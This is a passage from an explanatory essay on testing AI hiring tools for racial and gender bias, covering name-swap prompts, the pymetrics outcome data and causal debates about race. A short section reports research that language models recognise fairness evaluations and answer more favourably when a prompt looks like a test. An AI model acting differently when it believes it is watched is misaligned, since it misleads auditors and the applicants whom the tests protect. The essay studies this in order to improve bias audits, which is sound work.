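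Pairing every application with every name prevents this kind of imbalance, but the imbalance can return if a researcher analyzes only some of the combinations without checking that they are balanced.

### When a model recognizes the test

If a model answers more carefully when a prompt looks like a fairness test, the results may not describe its behavior elsewhere. Lukk cites two studies that make this a reasonable worry. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that language models can often recognize evaluations. Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that prompts resembling an evaluation drew more socially desirable answers in tests of gender bias.

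In an early example, *Computer says 'no'*, Louis Lippens showed ChatGPT two nearly identical profiles, one Dutch and one Black American, and it identified ethnic background as a difference between them. When he told it to judge the candidates on that difference, it declined. He therefore ran his experiment with one applicant per prompt, and the same model then gave applicants with Dutch names higher scores.

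Recognition could also explain why models split money equally among identical appeals. As evidence, Lukk notes that they rarely did so when the appeals differed in the cause of the need, even though those prompts were just as transparent. He concludes that equal splitting is specific to traits such as race and gender. But the cause of someone's need, unlike a name, can be a reason to give more or less. A better comparison would vary another detail that has no bearing on the decision.

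Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison with applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. In a separate session, they also asked the models what the request had been for, once with a list of possible answers and once as an open question.

| Applications in the ranking | What the names or details varied | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, open question |
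|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical | A hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different in quality | Race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different in quality | Names from one group only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models treated irrelevant hobbies exactly as they treated race, so equal treatment of identical applications is not limited to protected traits. But they described the hobby prompts as fairness or bias tests as often as they did the race prompts. Because recognition of the test and identical content always occurred together, the experiment can't show which one led to the ties. The models may also have given the correct answer simply because the applications were equally good. To separate these explanations, a researcher could tell a model that a disguised prompt is a fairness test and see whether the gaps shrink.

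The last two columns show how much measured recognition depends on how the question is asked. When given a list of answers that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose that answer for 74 percent of the prompts that contained no racial or gender contrast, so the list evidently suggested it. The open question is a better guide to what a model would notice without help, though a model may recognize a test and not mention it. The researchers also sorted the open answers with a keyword rule that they had not independently validated.

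Disguising a test works well, judging by the models' answers to the open question. The models also never described a prompt with a single application as a fairness test, which is reassuring for the many studies that show a model one applicant at a time. The transparent side-by-side test is the least informative design, because a model that ranks identical applications equally will appear perfectly fair in it, whatever it does when applicants differ.

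### Employers who notice, and applications that compete

Researchers who study employers have always had to disguise their tests, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés. Lukk's disguised prompts follow the same logic. Transparent prompts became possible only with language models, which answer even when they recognize the test.

Sending several applications to one employer creates another problem, because the applications can affect one another. Suppose each employer has one interview slot and would call either Emily or Lakisha if only one of them applied, but prefers Emily when both do. A researcher who sends one application per employer will find no gap, while one who sends both will find that Emily always gets the call. Phillips (2019) examined this kind of interference in correspondence studies. The fictitious applicants partly compete with each other, so the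 measured gap can depend on how many the researcher sends and how good they are.

Lippens points out in *Computer says 'no'* that putting each application in a separate prompt avoids both problems. The model then has no memory of the previous applicant and no limited number of interviews to give out. A ranking prompt makes the applicants compete again, as does the money task, where every extra dollar for one person comes from the others.

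Whether that competition is a flaw depends on the hiring decision being tested. If an employer's system scores each applicant separately and invites everyone above a cutoff, comparing applicants in the test adds an influence that real applicants would never face. If the system picks the best three from a batch, testing one applicant at a time leaves out the comparison, which is where a slight preference matters most.

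## Test prompts and real hiring systems

A test that compares applicants the way an employer does may still differ from real hiring in most other respects. For example, nobody gained or lost a job because of the ratings that Gaebler and colleagues collected for the Texas applications. Ecological validity is the extent to which a test result holds where people make the real decisions. Correspondence studies have fairly high ecological validity because the employers believe they are filling a job, but economists have long argued over how much can be inferred about the labor market from callbacks.

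### From the callback to the job

Callbacks matter because they lead to jobs. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) combines 12 experiments that recorded both callbacks and job offers. Majority applicants received 53 percent more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, and 145 percent more job offers. Among applicants who got a callback, majority applicants were therefore roughly 60 percent more likely to get an offer ($2.45/1.53 \approx 1.6$). The levels of discrimination a study found at the two stages were only weakly correlated (0.21). Experiments that follow applicants to an offer need live testers, so these results share the weaknesses of audit studies, but only a large error could account for a gap that more than doubles between callbacks and offers.

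Disparities compound across stages in the same way when software does the screening. If each of three steps passes Black applicants at 90 percent of the White rate, the whole process passes them at $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, of the White rate. A tester who examined only one step would see a ratio above the four-fifths mark, even though the ratio for the whole process is below it.

Another objection concerns where the applications go. Researchers answer ads more or less at random, while real job seekers choose. Heckman argued in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that a market's discrimination depends on the employers with whom minority workers actually end up, and that the average employer may be quite different. If $g_e$ is the gap at employer $e$, a correspondence study estimates the first of these quantities, and Heckman cares about the second:

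$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} g_e \qquad\qquad \sum_{e} w_e\, g_e$$

Here $w_e$ is the share of minority workers who end up at employer $e$. Suppose 20 of 100 employers never call Black applicants and the other 80 ignore race. A correspondence study will find a gap, but if Black workers know which 20 to avoid and the others have enough openings, none of them has to accept lower pay. In practice, workers seldom know which employers to avoid, and a longer search is itself a burden.

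The equivalent mistake in testing a model is to average over test prompts as though each were equally common in use. Applicants would also find it harder to avoid a biased model than a biased employer, because they can't see which software an employer has bought, and many employers may have bought the same product.

Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) proposed a way to give employers a real stake in their answers without deceiving them. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, they told 72 employers who were recruiting at the University of Pennsylvania that the résumés were hypothetical, but promised to use their ratings to match them with real graduating students. Careless answers would therefore have brought them unsuitable candidates. Each employer rated 40 résumés, giving separate ratings for how much they wanted to hire the person and how likely the person was to accept. A callback can reflect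 both judgments and doesn't separate them. On average, employers were no less interested in women or minority candidates, though those looking for science, engineering and math majors rated White women and minority men lower. Because employers know the résumés are hypothetical, those who want to look fair can adjust their ratings. The method also reaches only employers who agree to take part.

Testing a language model requires neither the deception nor the promise, and the model does not benefit from a good hire. Researchers can make the test more realistic by using the instructions, documents and other steps of a real hiring system, and by including the person who reads the model's answer.

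### More realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring prompts in which an instruction not to discriminate seemed to be enough to prevent bias. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10 percent of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, both in commercial models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and in open models. Every gap favored Black over White candidates or women over men. Anti-bias instructions no longer reliably removed the gaps, but an intervention inside the model did.

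The instruction to be selective also raises the threshold for passing, which can widen a gap in pass rates even if the model's assessments of the candidates don't change. Context doesn't always matter so much. In the Texas study, changing it barely affected the gaps, perhaps because the prompt already contained a job description and a full application, which left less for extra context to add. Employers still can't assume that a model will pass with their own instructions added just because it passed with a bare prompt.

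For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, changed the user's name, and had another model compare the replies and look for harmful stereotypes. They covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, from writing stories to preparing résumés. When a name changed the reply, the difference reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1 percent of the time. Human raters mostly agreed with the comparing model about gender, but less often about race.

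Few outsiders could run this test, since it requires access to private conversations. It also measures something different from a hiring test, because the person named is the user and no employer is choosing among applicants. Counting stereotypes will miss a polite reply that suggests asking for $1,000 less.

### Several models in a row

Before showing applications to a chatbot, a large employer may filter them with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and keep the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated that step with three models, more than 500 résumés and a similar number of job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favored White-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's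 names in 11 percent. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* emphasizes that Black men fared especially badly.

The 85 percent is a share of statistical tests, so it doesn't measure how many applicants would have lost a place. Wilson and Caliskan also found that the results depended on document length and on how often the name appears in ordinary text. Name frequency is one of the confounds that a race comparison has to exclude. The models are old by now, but their bias ran in the opposite direction from that of most chat models of the same period. That would make sense if developers train chat models to answer fairly and do much less of that for models that only measure similarity. Someone who tested only the chatbot at the end of such a process could find a small preference for Black applicants and miss that the earlier step had removed many of them.

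Models now also write job applications. In *Automating Inequality?*, a paper from Bocconi University in Milan published in *PNAS* in November 2026, six models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and then scored them and suggested salaries. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the six were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The résumés for women put more stress on friendliness and helping colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier could still identify the applicant's gender from the wording 81 percent of the time.

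As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) explains, the design separates the wording from the later evaluation. Let $S(t,l)$ be the average score of résumés that a model wrote for gender $t$ and then judged under the stated gender $l$. The gap in favor of men is

$$S(M,M) - S(F,F) = \left[S(M,M) - S(F,M)\right] + \left[S(F,M) - S(F,F)\right]$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the text while the stated gender stays the same. The second measures the effect of changing only the stated gender, which is all that a name-swap test measures. Both contributed. In occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men, and in a simulated first screening they made the shortlist 4.8 percentage points less often. Where more than 80 percent of workers are women, they scored higher than men by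 about the same margin. Across all 98 occupations, the difference in score was close to zero.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) saw much the same thing in over 14,000 synthetic Mexican résumés. Women scored higher when relabeled as men for jobs such as truck driver, and men scored higher when relabeled as women for nursing and primary school teaching. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, suggests that earlier studies of gender contradicted one another because the effect of gender depends on the job. This may well explain some of the contradictions, but it doesn't explain the conflicting results on race. The Texas applicants wanted to teach, a job that women mostly do, so the models' preference for women there might not extend to engineering.

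When told the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries that were 1.6 percent lower for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186 a month in the occupations where women's real pay lags most. When names signaled gender instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 leaned toward higher suggestions for women. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, while asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent.

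The applicants in this experiment were all invented, and a model given few facts about an applicant has to make up the rest. Adding detail about education and experience reduced the differences in the text but not the bias in scoring. In an earlier experiment described by Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced than men when given the same starting information, and it gave older men higher ratings. Real applicants know their own age and can correct a draft that gets it wrong.

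*Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) examines what happens when language models rewrite real résumés. Three open models rewrote résumés from before ChatGPT to fit particular job ads, and the study measured success by how similar the résumé was to the ad. One round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences contained something that the original didn't support. Even after that content was removed or replaced, more than a third of the original top five were displaced.

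Pappalardo didn't vary race or gender, but the rewritten résumés also became more alike, which makes a slight preference for a name more likely to change the ranking. A test on résumés that people wrote unaided might therefore understate how often a name changes the ranking today.

### The person who reads the recommendation

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision, but how much this helps depends on how often that person disagrees with the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. Participants with no recommendations or unbiased ones chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favored one group, participants chose that group's candidates up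 to 90 percent of the time. Some followed the biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a noticeably worse candidate. A recruiter who sees that the software has ranked a weak applicant first has more reason to object. Professional recruiters are also accountable for their choices, unlike people in an online experiment. The result suggests that human review can't be counted on to remove a bias when candidates are close, which is when a small bias matters.

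A recruiter may also see only what the software passes on. In the simulated workflow of Keita and colleagues, models wrote a description of each applicant. The women's descriptions were warmer, largely because the models repeated phrases that the researchers had put into the résumés. A recruiter who read only the description would still get the gender cue, but it would now look like part of an evaluator's assessment.

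### Four million applications

All of this evidence comes from simulations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, has the largest body of data from a hiring system in use. The data come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other companies, and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

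The pymetrics system assesses applicants by their results in 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning. It is not a language model and doesn't read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The classifier gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, 41.8 percent of applications were not recommended.

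Pymetrics sold its games partly on their fairness. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring* (2019) describes how the company designed the games to avoid scores that correlate with protected groups, checked each game's measurements for effects on those groups, and released its auditing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use. Researchers at the company later published selection rates for many groups, and the differences were too small to attract a regulator's attention.

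Bommasani and colleagues reproduced that result when they pooled all the applications, then looked at each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and corrected for the number of positions tested.

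| Group | Recommended, all applications pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Although the pooled ratios are well above 0.8, about 82 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants. About 47 positions had adverse impact on Asian applicants and received 14.7 percent of their applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the most-selected group's rate in those positions, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward. The shortfall is about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants,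 far more than the 5.8-point gap between Black and White applicants in the pooled data.

Real applicants were therefore more exposed than a count of positions suggests. The opposite would happen if workers could avoid the worst employers. Part of this effect is statistical, because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants, but the pattern also shows why Heckman's weights matter.

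### Why the pooled figures looked fine

An average can hide such gaps in several ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The gender gaps in the Bocconi experiment canceled out in the same way.

Pooling results across positions can make a system appear to favor a group of applicants even when it doesn't favor them for any position. Suppose a system recommends 50 percent of White applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants for one position, and 90 and 70 percent for a less selective one. Both positions fail the four-fifths rule. If 80 percent of White applicants apply for the more selective position and 80 percent of Black applicants apply for the other, the pooled rates are 58 percent for White applicants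 and 63 percent for Black applicants. The pooled rate is higher for Black applicants because most of them applied for the less selective position.

The third possibility is dilution, in which a few large gaps are pooled with many small ones. Judging by the published numbers, dilution doesn't seem to be the full explanation at pymetrics. Black applicants submitted about 155,000 applications, so the pooled gap of 5.8 points means about 9,000 missing recommendations. The shortfall in the flagged positions alone was larger. This comparison is rough because the two figures use somewhat different comparison groups, but something outside the flagged positions must have offset part of that shortfall. Either some gaps ran the other way, or Black applicants tended to apply where pass rates were high.

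Bommasani and colleagues argue that bias should be measured separately for each position because selection is assessed job by job under US guidelines, although the official example for New York City's audit law combines all positions. Their argument doesn't depend on the law, because an applicant for a finance job gains nothing when a warehouse's model gives applicants like them high scores.

The analysis could exaggerate the gaps because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and in a small sample the best rate is partly luck. As a rough check, the same procedure flagged only 0.5 percent of positions for White applicants. A more serious problem is that about 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications and positions as a result, which seems right for the totals. But the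 rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from people who don't.

### The same people rejected again

Because one company supplied all the models, the researchers could also follow individuals from employer to employer. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each application had an independent 41.8 percent chance of failing, the figure would be about 3 percent. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent were recommended for none. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. Even when companies used different models, pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a single poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year.

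For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on 108 companies and found that rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions. They conclude that the repeated rejections may be distinctive of screening by a single supplier. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his coauthors designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so even employers that share no software will tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data contain no independent measure of quality, which Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of this finding.

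They also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also sampled only from models connected to a person's actual applications through shared applicants. In that sample, a person had to apply to 25 jobs to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

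Pymetrics didn't record what employers did next, so it is uncertain how often a missing recommendation meant a rejection. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so few employers can have read them all. In smaller searches, 18 to 31 percent of applicants whom the software ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist, according to earlier work that Bommasani and colleagues cite.

### What a name swap would have found at pymetrics

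A name-swap test of these models would have found a gap of exactly zero, because they receive game results and no names, and the same results always produce the same score. In the terms used for the Bocconi résumés, the label has no effect and the whole gap between groups comes from the material being judged. A classifier that learns to recognize an employer's current staff can pick up traits that are more common in one group without ever being told who belongs to it. A name-swap test would not have revealed this, however carefully it handled names, noise and question format.

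The outcome data can't explain the gaps. Economists had the same problem with wage regressions, which showed a difference between groups but not how much of it reflected qualities an employer has good reason to want. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, or of whether the games predict job performance. A name swap avoids the problem by keeping the rest of the dossier the same.

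Outcome data can also miss unequal treatment that a name swap would catch. Suppose a model takes a tenth of a point off every application with a Black-sounding name, and the Black applicants for one job have résumés that are a tenth of a point stronger. Both groups pass at the same rate, so the hiring looks fair, but each Black applicant would have scored higher without a Black-sounding name.

Test prompts also require less access than studies of real hiring decisions. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, and an employer can test a model before using it to screen applicants. Outcome data exist only after the decisions are made, and usually only the vendor has them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share such data.

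A vendor whose models read résumés could compare selection rates by position among real applicants, then rerun the same applications under other names, with the employer's own prompt and cutoff. This would be less work than it took to run 939 people through 495 models. The rerun would show how much of each gap comes from the name and how much from the rest of the application.

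## What changing a name shows about the effect of race

Rerunning an application under a different name shows the effect of the name. People usually want to know the effect of race, which can mean at least four different things. Two careful studies of the same model can give opposite answers and both be correct, because they have different estimands, the exact quantities they set out to measure.

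### Four quantities for one applicant

Write $f(x, n)$ for the score a model gives dossier $x$ under name $n$, averaged over enough reruns to remove the noise. Consider an invented applicant for a teaching job, a Black woman named Lakisha. The model gives her 70 points out of 100, and gives the same dossier 68 points under the name Emily. The effect of this name on this dossier is

$$f(x, \text{Lakisha}) - f(x, \text{Emily}) = 70 - 68 = +2$$

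Researchers can measure how changing a name affects a model's output just by rerunning the model with different names, without assuming anything about race. But a difference in output doesn't establish that race caused it, because the model may be reacting to the name as a rare word.

A researcher who wants to generalize needs the effect of a class of names:

$$E_{n \sim P_B}[f(x, n)] - E_{n \sim P_W}[f(x, n)]$$

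Here $P_B$ and $P_W$ describe how common each name is among Black and White women. Suppose distinctively Black names gain 2 points on average, a fifth of Black women have one, and every other name scores the same as Emily. The effect is then $0.2 \times 2$, or +0.4. A study that uses only distinctive names would report +2. Either figure is legitimate if the researcher says which names it covers.

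The third quantity is the effect of the race that the model infers. Suppose the model always infers that Lakisha is Black and Emily is White. It also infers that Lakisha is working-class, which lowers her score by one point. The effect of inferred race must then be +3, because $3 - 1 = 2$. Isolating this effect requires information equivalence or some way to measure and subtract the effects of the other inferences.

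Finally, race may have shaped the dossier itself. Let $X(b)$ and $N(b)$ be the dossier and name Lakisha has, and $X(w)$ and $N(w)$ those she would have had if she had grown up White. In that life she might have gone to a better-funded school and found her first job sooner. Suppose the model would give that dossier 74 points under the name Emily:

$$f(X(b), N(b)) - f(X(w), N(w)) = 70 - 74 = -4$$

No prompt can supply $X(w)$. It has to come from a theory of how race affects schooling, work and everything else on a résumé.

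| Effect of | What a researcher needs | Result for Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| This name | Repeated runs under both names | +2 |
| A class of names | Many names from a stated population | +0.4 |
| The race the model infers | Evidence that nothing else the name suggests affects the score | +3 |
| Race over a whole life | A causal theory of how race shaped the dossier | −4 |

So the model favors Lakisha's name by 2 points, and being Black has still cost her 4.

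### Race as something a decision maker perceives

Statisticians who define causes through experiments have long doubted that race can be a cause. Their slogan is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can change an applicant's race on the day she applies. Changing it at birth, if that were possible, would also change her schooling, jobs and accent, so little else about her could be held constant.

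Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the problem by studying the employer and defining the treatment as the employer's perception of the applicant's race. The treatment begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. A study can hold fixed whatever happened before then, but whatever comes later may be a consequence of the perception.

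This timing can decide a court case. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a suit in which the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of targeting Latino drivers. The department's expert analyzed 20,059 traffic stop forms. The judge faulted him for leaving out, among other things, how drivers behaved toward the officer after the stop. But an officer who has already seen that a driver is Latino may provoke the driver or record behavior as suspicious that would not seem so in another driver. Adjusting for the recorded behavior could therefore hide the discrimination the study was meant to find.

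The approach is useful because it lets researchers ask a well-defined question without first settling what race is. It also suits the usual complaint against an employer, who wasn't responsible for the applicant's schooling. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Greiner and Rubin grant that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

It also assumes that a perception has the same effect however it arises. That may not hold for language models, since the results in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues depended heavily on which cue was used.

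### Race as a bundle

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin color, dialect, name and neighborhood. An experiment can change one of these elements but not all of them. They also prefer to call the treatment a signal, because a researcher controls what an employer sees but rarely observes what the employer perceives.

If race is a bundle of separate elements, the conflicting results from names, dialect and chat history are not a problem. Each test measured the effect of a different element, and those effects may not be equal.

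Two objections to treating race as a bundle of elements have some force. Kohler-Hausmann argues that each element gets its effect from the rest of the bundle, so its effect may change if the other elements do. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that the bundle view doesn't explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names such as Maurice because too few people recognized them as Black, which makes much more sense if a name is a sign of race than if it is a part of race.

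### The objection that all else cannot be equal

Kohler-Hausmann rejects both proposals. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on makeup to pass as a White man in New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. She accepts that experiments of this kind can reveal discrimination but denies that they do so by isolating race.

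She argues that an employer could see two applicants who are identical except for race only if race were a surface detail like freckles. Race in the United States is instead a social position that slavery, segregation and exclusion created, and it affects what other facts about a person mean. She compares looking for the effect of race alone to asking what difference it makes to be Germany rather than Uruguay with history, language and institutions held fixed, which leaves nothing to compare.

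In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) apply the argument to the usual formula. Researchers studying prosecutors compare $Y(D=b, X=x)$ with $Y(D=w, X=x)$, where $D$ is the race the prosecutor perceives and $X$ is the rest of the file. Suppose $X$ records no earlier arrests. A prosecutor who knows that Black men face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record surprising for a Black man but ordinary for a White one. If police arrested both men in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location is odd only for the White man. In both examples, the two men have the same entry in $X$ but differ in how unusual that entry is for someone of their race.

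Employers may also interpret the same college degree differently depending on the applicant's name. One employer may conclude that Lakisha overcame more than Emily to earn it, while another may suspect that the college admitted her with lower grades. These inferences would produce gaps in opposite directions.

The argument also complicates the advice to match names on social class. If assuming that someone is poor is part of seeing her as Black, then matching on class removes part of the effect of race instead of a confound. In the example, the effect of inferred race becomes +2 instead of +3. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a researcher who matches anyway is relying on a moral view about which applicants deserve equal treatment, and should state that view. They don't answer the narrower objection that the name Lakisha suggests a poorer background than a typical Black woman's.

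Their strongest example comes from an earlier study in which Kohler-Hausmann found that prosecutors charged White people arrested for minor offenses more often than Black people with similar files. Whether this is discrimination against White people depends on whether it is acceptable for prosecutors to take into account that police arrest Black people more readily. The higher ratings that models gave the Black versions of the Texas applications raise the same question. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* argues that a screener that favors any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Many people would agree, but this is a view about fairness, which prompting models cannot establish.

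### Testing the effect of a social category

Weinberger replies that a socially created category can still have effects that a simple experiment detects. Buyers pay more for an original painting than for a near-perfect forgery only because of how a society values art. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but can label an original as a forgery and see the bids fall. The label matters because it tracks authenticity outside the experiment, just as a name on a résumé matters because it tracks race.

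He concedes that this works only when a researcher can list the signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, a theater production had actors of the opposite sex repeat the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton more than they had disliked her, partly because he smiled so much. But people read a man's smile differently, so this wasn't a fair test of whether her gender had hurt her. A fair test would have to change the smile too, then the posture, the jokes, and eventually the whole performance. A written application is much easier to change fairly, because it contains few signals of race.

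Weinberger, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann all accept that Bertrand and Mullainathan found discrimination. Weinberger convincingly explains why changing a name is a meaningful test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that calling the result discrimination requires a further judgment about which applicants an employer ought to treat alike. Weinberger largely agrees, since he says we need a normative assumption about the employment setting to conclude that an employer who weighs qualifications is not discriminating.

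### Which objections weaken for a model

Some of the difficulties arise with human decision makers but not with a language model. A model answers under both names, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate a missing reply. The doubt about manipulation also matters less, because the researcher claims only to be changing a word in a prompt. And because there is only one decision maker, the researcher doesn't have to assume that every employer has the same idea of race.

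The argument about meaning survives, because models learned from text by people who read credentials in light of race. But part of it becomes testable. Let $c$ be a credential, such as a teaching award, and compare what it adds under each name:

$$[f(x+c, \text{Lakisha}) - f(x, \text{Lakisha})] - [f(x+c, \text{Emily}) - f(x, \text{Emily})]$$

If the same award counts for more under one name than under another, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to calling this an interaction, because the word implies that the award has a value of its own that race then modifies. A researcher can try to find such a value by submitting the dossier with no name, but the model may infer a race from the rest of the text, or treat an unnamed applicant as it treats White applicants.

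Researchers can also test the name's effect by changing its position in the prompt. Most chat models process each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the name can affect how the model processes the credentials only if it comes before them. Even when the name comes last, the final score can still draw on both. If the score gap shrank when the name moved to the end, that would suggest that the name had been changing how the model read the dossier. The researcher would have to rule out a simpler effect of word order, for example by moving an irrelevant detail in the same way.

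The effect of inferred race is harder to define for a model than for a person. We can usually assume that an employer forms some belief about an applicant's race. But OLMo-2 never identified writers of African American English as Black, even though it answered them differently from other writers. If nothing in a model corresponds to a single belief about race, the effect of that belief has no definite value. Researchers have started to look for representations of race inside models and alter them directly.

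### Disadvantage already in the dossier

A name swap leaves the dossier alone, so it can't detect unfairness that shaped the dossier. In *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), Bohren, Hull and Imas separate the two. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people of different groups whose dossiers match. Total discrimination is the difference between people who are equally qualified, whatever their dossiers look like:

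$$\text{total} = E[Y \mid B, q] - E[Y \mid W, q]$$

Here $q$ measures qualification, such as how well someone teaches. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that direct discrimination doesn't explain.

Discrimination by earlier employers can leave a gap on a minority applicant's résumé before the present employer sees it. In the hiring experiments that Quillian, Lee and Oliver combined, majority applicants received 2.45 times as many job offers as comparable minority applicants. If both apply at the same rate, a search that takes a majority applicant two months would take a minority applicant about five. The extra three months appear on the résumé as a gap, and a model can score the applicant lower for it without seeing a name.

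In the example, growing up White would have raised the score of Lakisha's dossier by 6 points, from 68 to 74 under the name Emily. Suppose 2 of those points reflect skills she never had the chance to learn, and the other 4 arise because her record understates how well she teaches. An equally good White teacher would then score 72. Direct discrimination is +2, systemic discrimination is −4, and the total is −2. Researchers can measure the total by comparing actual people, without imagining another life for Lakisha. But they need a fair measure of teaching ability, and past discrimination may have distorted that too.

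Computer scientists have a related standard. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with the consequences of that change allowed to follow:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

$A$ is the person's group, $X$ is the record, and $U$ is everything about the person that the group doesn't affect. The equation holds $U$ fixed and lets the record change, whereas a name swap holds the record fixed.

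"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even if it doesn't know their race. Changing the race on the form would not change the price, so the insurer passes a swap test, but it fails counterfactual fairness because the same driver, had they been of another race, might have bought a different car and paid less.

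The two standards can conflict. A model that gave Lakisha's dossier 68 points under either name would pass the swap but score her 6 points below what she would have had in the other life. To close that gap using the same credentials, it would have to add 6 points for her name, and it would then fail the swap by 6 points. The model in the example adds 2 points and fails both standards. So a gap in favor of Black-sounding names, like the one in Texas, could bring a model closer to counterfactual fairness, though nobody has shown that it does.

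Kohler-Hausmann's objection is also strongest against counterfactual fairness, which requires deciding what about a person would stay the same if their race changed. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, since studies of race often violate the conditions for inferring causation. That seems reasonable for the effect of race over a whole life, but it need not extend to the effect of a name, because the researcher assigns the name.

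### The Texas applications without names

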